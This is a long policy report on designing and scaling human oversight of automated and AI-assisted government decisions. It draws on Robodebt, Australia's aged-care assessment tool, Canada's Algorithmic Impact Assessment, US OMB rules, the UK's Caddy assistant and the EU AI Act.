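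The directive excludes software that performs calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, though even a simple system can fall within scope if its rules come from officials' own experience and judgement. It also excludes national security systems, and systems that predate April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. Some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt by statute. The scope is still broad enough that departments must assess some tools that turn out to matter little. Canada accepts this extra work and varies the safeguards that follow the assessment according to the level of impact.

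### Statutes that authorise full automation

Finland and Germany have laws that allow agencies to make decisions without an official, but only in certain kinds of cases. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over what to do nor a margin of judgement in deciding whether the legal conditions are met. An agency therefore cannot use the section to automate questions that require an official to weigh the circumstances.

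Finland's legislation took effect on 1 May 2023. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, described the bill as limited to rule-based and fully automated decision-making. According to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, the law allows automation where a matter needs no case-specific consideration, or where a person has already assessed the factors that need it. Under the second condition, a caseworker could, for example, judge whether a claimant is able to work, and software could then apply fixed rules and issue the decision.

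Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, automates only matters that need no separate investigation and does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions against its customers. It says the new legislation gives it a legal basis to automate other decisions, which the GDPR would otherwise prohibit. Under limits like these, the disability agency could use software to confirm age and residence but could not let the statistical model decide whether someone is too ill to work.

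The Finnish law still has a gap for software that drafts decisions. PRH, the patent and registration office, also uses software to draft decisions for an officer, and it does not regard this as automated decision-making under the Act. A Finnish agency that could not let a learning model refuse a claim might therefore still let one draft the refusal, subject to the GDPR and other law. If the officer then signed nearly every draft, the claimant would have a better argument under SCHUFA than under the Finnish statute.

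### Batches, triage and automatic approvals

Suppose a system recommends 200 grants each morning and an official approves them all with one click. Under the ICO's draft criteria, these are automated decisions because nobody has considered each person's case. OPM's reasoning supports the same conclusion, since an official who approves outputs without reading them gives no justification of her own. The decisions probably also count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, although it does not define "solely" and the court in SCHUFA did not base its ruling on a cursory human review. Under the rules for Britain's intelligence services, however, they might not count as automated, because the official had an opportunity to reject them. Canada's directive applies whether or not an official approves the recommendations. In Finland or Germany, an agency could lawfully remove the approval step if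 the grants need no individual judgement and the other conditions are met. If the grants do need judgement, approving them unread looks like a way of automating them without authority.

Triage is harder to classify. An agency might use a fraud score to choose which claims an investigator reads and pay the rest automatically. Those payments are automated decisions, though few recipients will object. If the agency keeps paying the selected claimants and the investigator starts with an open mind, a court could reasonably find that selection has no significant effect under EU or UK law. If the agency suspends payment in the meantime, the selection itself may have a significant effect. The ICO gives the comparable example of an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud. US agencies must presume that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. Canada's guide expressly covers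 both estimating the probability of fraud and sorting applications by machine-defined criteria.

OPM's argument is harder to sustain when software decides which job applications an official reads. If software ranks 500 applicants and an official reads only the top 30 files, she may review those 30 with complete independence. But the other 470 are rejected solely because of their ranking, since no official has looked at their records. By OPM's own reasoning, this use should count as high-impact unless someone also reviews the basis for those 470 applicants' scores.

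Automating approvals and leaving refusals to staff is attractive because it reserves staff time for the people with most to lose, but the approvals still fall under the general rules. The ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as having legal effects, and neither Article 22 nor OMB's definition is limited to harmful decisions. Of these rules, only Britain's law-enforcement test would exclude favourable decisions. Including them makes sense because a system can approve a claim but set the payment too low, and nobody would send that error to a caseworker.

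Refusals may also count as automated, even when a caseworker makes them. A caseworker who receives only the claims that the system did not approve knows its result before she opens the file. If she refuses nearly all of them, the referral itself may count as the decision under SCHUFA. According to *Automated decision-making*, by Finland's Legal Register Centre, the centre, a justice agency, instead refers matters to a person when they do not meet the conditions for automation. Software can issue a negative decision, which the person concerned can then ask the authority to review. An official is therefore needed when a case depends on judgement, even if the claim is granted, but not when a refusal follows from a fixed rule.

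## Designing oversight in before a system is built

An agency can add a reviewer to almost any finished system by putting an approve button at the end. It is much harder to give that reviewer, after launch, records the software never kept, evidence nobody collected, or a legal power to depart from the result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a reviewer at the end could have done very little. An agency that treats oversight as a design requirement settles questions of records, evidence and legal power first, when it can still decide not to automate a step that has no workable check.

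### How Robodebt produced debts

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. The Department of Human Services compared the two to find overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

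Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the system wrongly counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings and calculates a debt. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

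Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could require employers to supply payslips. The scheme passed this work to recipients, who had to account for earnings from years earlier, usually online. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, the software averaged the income and calculated the debt without an officer examining the case. BTW Media distinguishes between finding a discrepancy and proving a debt, and the tax data was sufficient only for the first.

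A reviewer who checked these debts before they went out would have found the arithmetic correct. To find the error, she would have needed fortnightly payslips, which the department had largely stopped collecting itself. The legal fault also predated the software. BTW Media notes that officials had identified a need for legislative change while developing the policy, and that the scheme went ahead anyway. The Royal Commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. That explains the scheme's scale better than its error, because an officer who averaged incomes by hand would have raised the same unlawful debts, only more slowly.

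Appeals corrected some individual debts but did not end the use of income averaging to calculate them. Many first-tier tribunal rulings rejected the method, yet the scheme ran until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling applied only to the case being heard, and the tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings. The department did not contest them at the second tier, where a loss would have been public. People who never appealed still had to pay. In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded a Federal Court case and announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

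When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement over Robodebt in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) gives a higher figure, at least 450,000 people wrongly assessed. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its final report, in July 2023, described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal".

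### The promised law

The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected should have a clear route to review and an explanation in plain language, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. But the Commission had asked the Commonwealth to "consider" legislative reform, so the government could accept that recommendation without committing to a bill.

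As of December 2026, Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that closed in January 2025, and in September 2026 the Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultations were continuing. That month Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. It would also require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including a power to override them, and generally prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The bill has little chance of passing without government support, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking site, lists no recorded vote.

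The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who are preparing legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions itself. This at least prompts them to consider the legal question before anyone writes the software. Parliament has already granted such authority piecemeal. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances in primary legislation, only some of which have safeguards. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that, from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects, even where a person makes the final decision.

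### An override removed from the design

Without a general law, each programme sets its own terms for oversight. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home-care funding older Australians receive and how urgently they need it. An assessor enters information about the person, and algorithms produce the classification. Assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to the results, according to HelloCare (2026). Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that a Senate hearing was told the decision to remove this power dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Officials therefore made this poor decision well over a year before the tool's launch.

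In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors have no legal authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman did not examine whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the scale of the harm is unknown. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these tested an earlier version.

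The department's argument for standard scoring deserves some weight. Funding is limited, and if every assessor could freely change the result, two people with the same needs might receive different support because one had a more generous assessor. But the department could limit overrides without banning them, for instance by requiring a second assessor to agree or by comparing override rates between regions.

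The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil, a doctor who researches health AI, cautions that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place. That is true, but a record of what assessors changed would help the department find the faults.

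### Choices to make early

Robodebt and the aged care tool both automated the wrong step. Robodebt's software could reasonably match tax records, but the available evidence was not enough for it to decide that someone owed money. The disability benefit agency described earlier faces a similar choice. Its model could score how likely a claimant is to meet the medical test, or it could flag files that lack the records a caseworker would need. If it flagged a file, someone would write to the claimant's doctor, so a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a loss of income.

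The agency must then decide whether the caseworker forms a view before she sees the output. The screen could hide the score and the draft decision until she has recorded a provisional answer. This takes longer, because she has to read the file as if there were no AI, but the agency learns how often the output changed her mind. It cannot find this out if she sees the output from the start. If this would take too long for every claim, the agency could do it for some of them.

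The information a reviewer sees matters as much as when she sees it. If a summary leaves out a consultant's letter, she cannot tell from the summary that the letter exists. The screen should therefore link each statement to its source page and list the documents the model did not receive. In Robodebt, an equivalent screen would have shown that the payslips were missing.

Many designs send uncertain cases to a person, and they usually define uncertainty by the model's score. A claim near the cut-off goes to an experienced caseworker, while a claim far from it is processed quickly. This fails for a claimant with few medical records, whose low score may be far from the cut-off. The agency needs a second rule based on the file, such as sending every claim with less than a year of records to a person, whatever the score.

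Logging takes little work to build in at the start, but nobody can recreate records the system never kept. To investigate a wrongful refusal, the agency would need the version of the model, the data it received, its output, what appeared on the caseworker's screen and what she decided. If the system stores only the final decision, an auditor cannot tell whether the caseworker overrode a bad recommendation or accepted one. The agency can also use logs to monitor staff, so when it designs the logging it should decide who may read the logs and for what purpose.

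Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off, and the agency needs criteria for switching it back on. In 2024 Australia began suspending some of its most severe automated welfare penalties because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The department responsible resumed them in October 2026, citing IT changes and better guidance and training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions (Brookes 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). If the department had published its conditions for a restart when it stopped the penalties, both sides could have checked whether it had met them.

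Stopping that system was relatively easy because suspending a penalty leaves people with their money, whereas stopping a system that grants benefits can leave people with nothing to live on. To stop such a system safely, a disability agency would need enough caseworkers who can still decide urgent claims unaided, and perhaps a rule that existing payments continue at their last rate. If the agency has cut those posts because the AI made them unnecessary, its managers will be reluctant to turn it off.

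### The Australian technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, published in July 2025, gives agencies a framework for making such choices in order. It consists of statements about what an agency needs to do, each with criteria marked "required" or "recommended". An agency that adopts the standard must satisfy every required criterion, whether it builds the system or buys it. For experiments and pilots, the standard is only guidance, intended to help them progress to full use.

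The standard groups its stages into three phases. The Discover phase covers design, data, training and evaluation. Its statements on people call for agencies to take a human-centred approach to design, build safety measures into the system, and define success before they test for it. In this phase, a disability agency would decide which step to automate, and what the caseworker sees and when. If the agency defined success only as faster decisions, it would not test whether caseworkers can find the model's mistakes.

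The Operate phase runs from integration through deployment to monitoring. Agencies need business continuity plans, a safe way to roll back a release and a process for resolving incidents. These statements correspond to the off switch and the fallback service. The standard says operations teams need to understand the system's capabilities and limitations. In the Retire phase, the agency plans the shutdown, carries it out and completes the documentation. For a benefit system, this should include keeping the logs long enough for late appeals, since a claimant may challenge a refusal after the model behind it has been shut down.

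Some statements apply throughout, including those on building staff skills, enabling audits and explaining outputs in a way that suits the use. They leave much to each agency's judgment, so two agencies could both take a human-centred approach and still disagree about whether a caseworker should see the score first.

The standard's scope is a larger limitation. The Digital Transformation Agency includes AI products for administrative decision-making but lists "automated decision-making" as out of scope, along with scripts that a person could repeat by hand. This probably means the standard covers decisions that use an AI model and excludes those that only follow fixed rules. Robodebt divided an annual figure by 26 and contained no AI model, so on this reading the standard would not have applied to it. Agencies may apply the standard to such systems voluntarily.

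### What the contract has to secure

An agency that buys its system can make all these choices and still lack the power to carry them out. If the contract does not give the agency access to the logs, the supplier may withhold them or charge for them. The supplier may also replace the model after launch, leaving the agency with test results for software it no longer uses.

The US government's rules for buying AI are in the OMB memo M-25-22, set out by Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. They exclude national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain some AI. The memo is firm about testing and looser about other terms that oversight depends on:

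| What the agency needs | What M-25-22 provides | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rights | Regular monitoring and evaluation, with the access and time needed for independent tests | Required |
| Notice of model changes | Notice before the vendor adds new AI features or components | Agencies "should consider" it |
| Control over new versions | Performance standards before release, or a return to the previous version | Encouraged |
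| Access to logs | No specific term; logs may fall under monitoring and documentation | Left to the agency |
| Exit | Terms on portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear licensing | Protection against lock-in required; the means can vary |

The testing terms are well designed. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, since a vendor could otherwise tune its model to the test. A disability agency could include several hundred cases with thin medical files that experienced caseworkers had already decided, and rerun them every quarter. Agencies may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or, where feasible, reproduce.

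The requirement to give notice of changes needs stronger wording than the memo suggests. A vendor might not regard a new version of the same language model as a new feature, even if it summarises medical files quite differently. A useful clause would cover any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources, and would give the agency time to repeat its tests before the change took effect. It could also require the vendor to keep the old version available in the meantime. Large suppliers may resist because maintaining old versions for one customer is expensive. A small agency has little bargaining power, but buying jointly with other agencies would help.

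The contract should state what the system logs, in what format, how long the supplier keeps the logs and whether the agency can retrieve them without asking. M-25-22 says that agencies' processes should keep the components needed to operate and monitor a system available for as long as necessary, which gives a contracting officer some basis for insisting on these terms. The same negotiation should cover exit terms. The memo encourages agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, but an agency will find it hard to act on those criteria if it cannot take its data and records elsewhere.

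### Caddy: an assistant built around a supervisor

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the UK government's in-house AI team, designed its assistant Caddy with a human check from the start. It developed Caddy with a Citizens Advice group in Greater Manchester. Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities that help people with problems such as debt, housing and benefits. Its advisers often have to find an answer while a client waits.

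When a client brings a problem to an adviser, the adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches trusted sources, including GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, and drafts an answer with references. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes how the draft reaches the adviser only after a supervisor has reviewed it. The adviser then talks to the client.

*Introducing Caddy* explains that the tool suits services where experienced staff already supervise advisers and can verify its answers, so the developers did not have to create the supervisor's role. The supervisor knows enough to judge a draft, has sources to check it against, and must approve it before it goes out. A caseworker who signs each refusal after 40 seconds also gives the final approval, but lacks the knowledge and sources to judge it.

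The government's case study, *Caddy*, gives initial results from the team's randomised controlled trial of the tool. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the answers without revision, and an answer took about four minutes to generate, check and return. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. A later government page, *Frontline services*, says Caddy halved response times in a randomised trial and more than 40 local offices now use it. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* says the initial roll-out covered six offices.

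These results are good evidence that Caddy helps advisers, but weaker evidence that the supervisor's check works. The 80% figure is the share of answers that supervisors approved, and some of those may have been wrong. Advisers can also be confident in a wrong answer. The published comparison did not separate the supervisor's effect from the software's, which would require a third group using Caddy without a supervisor. It would be safer for specialists to re-examine some approved answers and count the errors.

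### The case for deciding later

Caddy also illustrates the main objection to deciding on oversight early, which is that people discover what they need only by using a system. Supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, according to Stanford Justice Innovation. Vague questions produced poor answers, and the trusted sources did not always cover specialised welfare or debt cases. *Frontline services* now describes Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed", which is looser than having a supervisor review every draft.

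GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, developed in a similar way. In 2023 nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful, but early testing exposed problems with accuracy and safety. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team then defined six criteria for evaluating answers, including whether a response keeps strictly to the retrieved GOV.UK content. The team needed real conversations to learn which failures were common and how to measure them, though it could probably have listed accuracy as a concern on the first day.

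An approval given at a fixed checkpoint in March may also be a poor guide to the tool in use in September. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* says that the Incubator's tools change constantly, and that pausing development to evaluate a static version is not always feasible or desirable. Staff who must repeat a long review for every small improvement will also make fewer improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

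This is a strong argument against settling every detail in advance, but it applies to some of the choices above more than others. An agency can redesign a screen or change the threshold for human review in a few weeks, but it cannot easily obtain a missing legal power, recover logs it did not keep or renegotiate a signed contract. Legal powers, logging, contract terms and the fallback service therefore need settling before launch, while the rest can change as staff learn.

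Staff will mostly ask for fewer checks, since a supervisor's check takes time every day and its benefits are hard to see. Citizens Advice could use the record of supervisors' corrections to decide which checks to relax. If supervisors rarely changed answers about parking fines but often corrected those about debt, experienced advisers could approve the parking answers themselves, and a supervisor would still check the debt answers. Citizens Advice would restart the count of corrections whenever it adopted a new model.

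## Matching the amount of oversight to the risk

Careful review takes staff time, so an agency that checks every AI output equally will check each one only briefly. Suppose a benefit agency has 1,000 staff hours a week to review 20,000 address changes and 1,500 draft refusals of disability claims, all produced by its AI systems. Splitting the hours evenly allows less than three minutes per output. If software handles the address changes by itself, caseworkers can spend 40 minutes on each refusal. Some letters will go to the wrong address as a result, but that is easier to correct than the harm of months without an income.

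Governments match oversight to risk by sorting uses into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of safeguards. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for lower-risk uses.

Risk tiers usually rank uses of AI by how much harm an error could do. But assigning reviewers to high-risk uses is worthwhile only if they can catch the errors. If no caseworker could spot a system's mistakes, the agency needs better evidence or a narrower role for the system more than it needs extra sign-offs.

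### Canada's scoring system

Canada sets the tier with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers still describe the system it built. The current version, explained in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The calculation has four steps:

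1. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. The answers to the mitigation questions add up to a separate score, with a maximum of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four impact levels.

Questions about the data and the decision's impact carry almost two thirds of the risk points. The impact questions cover rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way to challenge the decision.

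The level determines what the Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and the requirements below follow the draft of that amendment in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

| Level | Score | Who makes the decision | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
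| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text already let systems decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II and required a human decision at levels III and IV. The draft adds that people at levels III and IV review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At every level, people can override the system, and the department must record overrides and use them to find faults. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American risk-management guidance to Canada.

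### Scoring the disability benefit model

The disability benefit agency's model uses health records, affects people's incomes and serves a group that often has difficulty challenging officials. The last column gives hypothetical scores for it:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | The benefit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
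| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **96** |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the model in level III. If the agency earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction. If it earns 62, it passes the threshold and the tool deducts 14.4 points from the raw score. That leaves 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, and the model drops to level II. Any raw score between about 86 and 99 can drop from level III to level II in this way.

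At level III, a caseworker has to make the final decision on each claim. At level II, the directive would let the system refuse the claimant with the thin medical record without anyone opening her file first. An expert would still have to review the system before launch, staff would take part in quality assurance, and the claimant would receive an explanation of the main factors behind the refusal.

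A level II score does not give the agency legal power to automate. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, partly to confirm that the programme has the authority it needs. If the benefit statute reserves the decision for an official, the official still has to make it.

The deduction gives departments a reason to do useful work, and a system with good data and a proper audit trail probably is safer. But the mitigation points are interchangeable. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77, so a department could earn none of those and still qualify. Strong privacy protection would also help it reach the threshold, although privacy doesn't help a claimant whose records are incomplete. Whatever the system's score, a wrongful refusal of disability benefit fits the directive's description of level III impacts, which are difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing. It would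 be better to let mitigation reduce the other requirements while keeping a human decision for every refusal that depends on medical judgement.

The instructions for missing information are harder to defend. If a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions a missing answer lowers the score. Suppose the contractor will not tell the agency how its algorithm works or where some of its data came from, and the unknown answers remove 12 points. The raw score falls to 84, just under 50%, and the model is placed at level II without any deduction for mitigation. The second assessment should correct this if the agency has learned more by then, but the supplier may still be withholding the same information.

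The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a more ordinary case, scored with an older version of the questionnaire. A system for managing employment insurance work had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score was also 30, which put it in level I, so it needed neither peer review nor direct human involvement in decisions.

### More review for refusals

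Veterans Affairs Canada varies the amount of review within a single system, its Claim Summary Tool. The tool summarises a veteran's disability benefit application and medical and service records for the official who decides the claim. The listing for the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the summary as structured, with links to the original documents.

Veterans Affairs Canada explains that an official can approve a claim without reading every document if the summary supports a favourable decision. Otherwise, the official must read the whole file before finalising the decision. Officials therefore spend more time on claims that might be refused, and an omission from the summary should usually lead to a longer wait rather than a refusal. This rule would help a claimant with a thin record more than simply having an official approve a finished draft.

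The rule has limits. An official who has just read an unpersuasive summary may read the full file with a less open mind than one who starts with the file. A summary could also support approval but omit a condition that would have raised the payment. The department says it compared decisions made with and without the tool and found the summaries accurate and reliable, but its public explanation gives no error rates. The department tells veterans in the decision letter when the tool was used, and they can request the summary, which helps them spot what it missed.

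### The US minimum practices

The US federal rules place special duties on a single tier of AI uses, those that count as high-impact under the principal-basis test, and all of these uses must meet the same minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists these practices. Before launch, an agency must test the system and assess its impact. After launch, it must monitor the system for adverse effects, train and assess the people who work with it, and provide fail-safes that minimise harm. The agency must also give people a consistent way to appeal and end users a way to give feedback. Under the OMB memo, each agency must also arrange an independent review before an official accepts the risk.

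The memo requires human oversight suited to the use but, unlike Canada's upper levels, does not require a person to make the final decision. Agencies can therefore choose a check that fits. A hospital tool that highlights a possible tumour needs different supervision from a system that screens job applicants. But two agencies can also meet the same requirement with very different amounts of human attention.

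An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, for instance because meeting it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must report the waiver publicly. An agency that neither meets a practice nor has a waiver for it must stop using the system.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the practices to their existing AI uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and compared their answers with their inventories.

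The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact uses, reported the most about compliance. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the practices. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply.

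Other claims of compliance also had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. There was no information about appeals for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

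Some agencies have reclassified AI uses they had labelled high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from an AI records management system. FedScoop found that the Energy Department did the same for its two deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department did not respond to a request for comment. The changes may well be right, since an office assistant that helps staff write emails is not the principal basis for any significant decision. But the label depends on how staff use the tool, and the same assistant would be high-impact if managers used it to rank job applicants.

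The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop reported. Homeland Security's missing inventory mattered most because the department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. A partial government shutdown had kept the department at reduced capacity for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Agencies had been preparing for more than a year, since many of the practices carried over from the Biden administration's March 2024 policy.

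Waivers were rare. FedScoop found only one in use, the Energy Department's waiver of the independent review for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects more waivers as agencies settle into the rules, and regards them as a useful sign of how risk management is going. Relabelling a use may leave only a changed entry, without the public reason that a waiver provides.

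Later evidence does not suggest that the gaps closed quickly. Brookings found that risk information was missing for most deployed high-impact uses. That finding is hard to reconcile with the report from Veterans Affairs, whose 90 uses are about a fifth of all high-impact entries. Either the government-wide data did not include the department's update, or Brookings counted some of the department's entries as incomplete. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since called for better classification.

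### Australia, New South Wales and the EU

Australia's federal policy also starts with the agency's own judgement. Version 2.0, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to assess the impact of AI uses within its scope, including those that materially influence administrative decisions. The assessor first rates the likelihood and consequences of possible harms. Uses with only low risks need no further assessment, while others need a full assessment covering matters such as fairness, safety, privacy and how people can contest the result. Agencies must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency so that one office knows where the riskiest systems are, but each agency remains responsible for its own uses and decides whether to proceed.

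New South Wales goes further in its 2026 AI assessment framework, under which agencies assess their own projects and a review committee examines those with the highest risk. Such a committee can question only the projects that reach it, but it has no launch date of its own to meet. For the disability benefit model, it could ask why the agency believed that caseworkers would notice missing records.

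Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. There is no score to calculate, because the Act itself lists the high-risk uses. The organisation instead describes:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
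- how it will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but does not have to wait for approval. If the disability agency had noticed the risk to claimants with sparse medical records, it would have to name that group and say what its caseworkers would do about the risk. A written description is more informative than a number, but a regulator cannot easily compare hundreds of them, and a vague one may pass without comment. The requirement now starts on 2 December 2027, like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses.

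### Agencies grade themselves

Canada, the United States and Australia all leave the initial risk grading to the agency that wants to use the system. This makes sense because the agency knows the programme, the claimants and what staff will do with the output, but a low grade also saves it work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register, observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies carry them out.

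Optimism is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. A manager who has spent a year on a project will tend to choose the milder answer when two seem defensible, and near a boundary between risk levels, a few such answers are enough to lower the project's level. Canada provides some protection by publishing the completed assessments and recommending a team with varied expertise in its guidance. The Treasury Board team that maintains the questionnaire describes it as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and has revised its questions and scoring over time.

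Outside experts are the strongest check, and the draft amendment asks them to review the assessment as well as the system, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires this review only from level II upwards. If a department wrongly grades a system at level I, no outside expert has to review it. The same gap exists in New South Wales, where the committee concentrates on projects that agencies have already rated as risky, and in Australia, where a low rating ends the assessment early.

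A central office could close much of this gap by re-grading a small random sample of low-rated systems each year. If a second team placed one system in five at a higher level, the office would know the grades were unreliable. Departments would also know that someone might check their grades. The United States could do the same with uses that lose the high-impact label, starting with those relabelled just before a deadline.

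### Sorting tasks instead of systems

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, proposes a test that comes before any of these. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the group, sorts tasks by two properties. A task's variability is how far its demands change from case to case. Its rights vulnerability is whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. The examples in this table apply his matrix to the disability agency:

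| | Errors unlikely to affect rights, and usually reversible | Errors could interfere with rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine task** | Suitable for AI: answering questions about opening hours | Feasible, perhaps unsuitable: applying a fixed payment rate |
| **Varied task** | Perhaps suitable, for trials: grouping comments about the website | Unsuitable: judging whether a fluctuating illness prevents work |

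Canada's questionnaire is used to set safeguards on the assumption that the department will use the system. Even a level IV rating leads only to more review and higher-level approval. Mackenzie-Gray Scott concludes instead that agencies should keep AI out of varied tasks where rights are at stake. Errors in such tasks are likely to be common and hard to detect, and the human intervention needed to make the system safe would often take as much time as the system saved.

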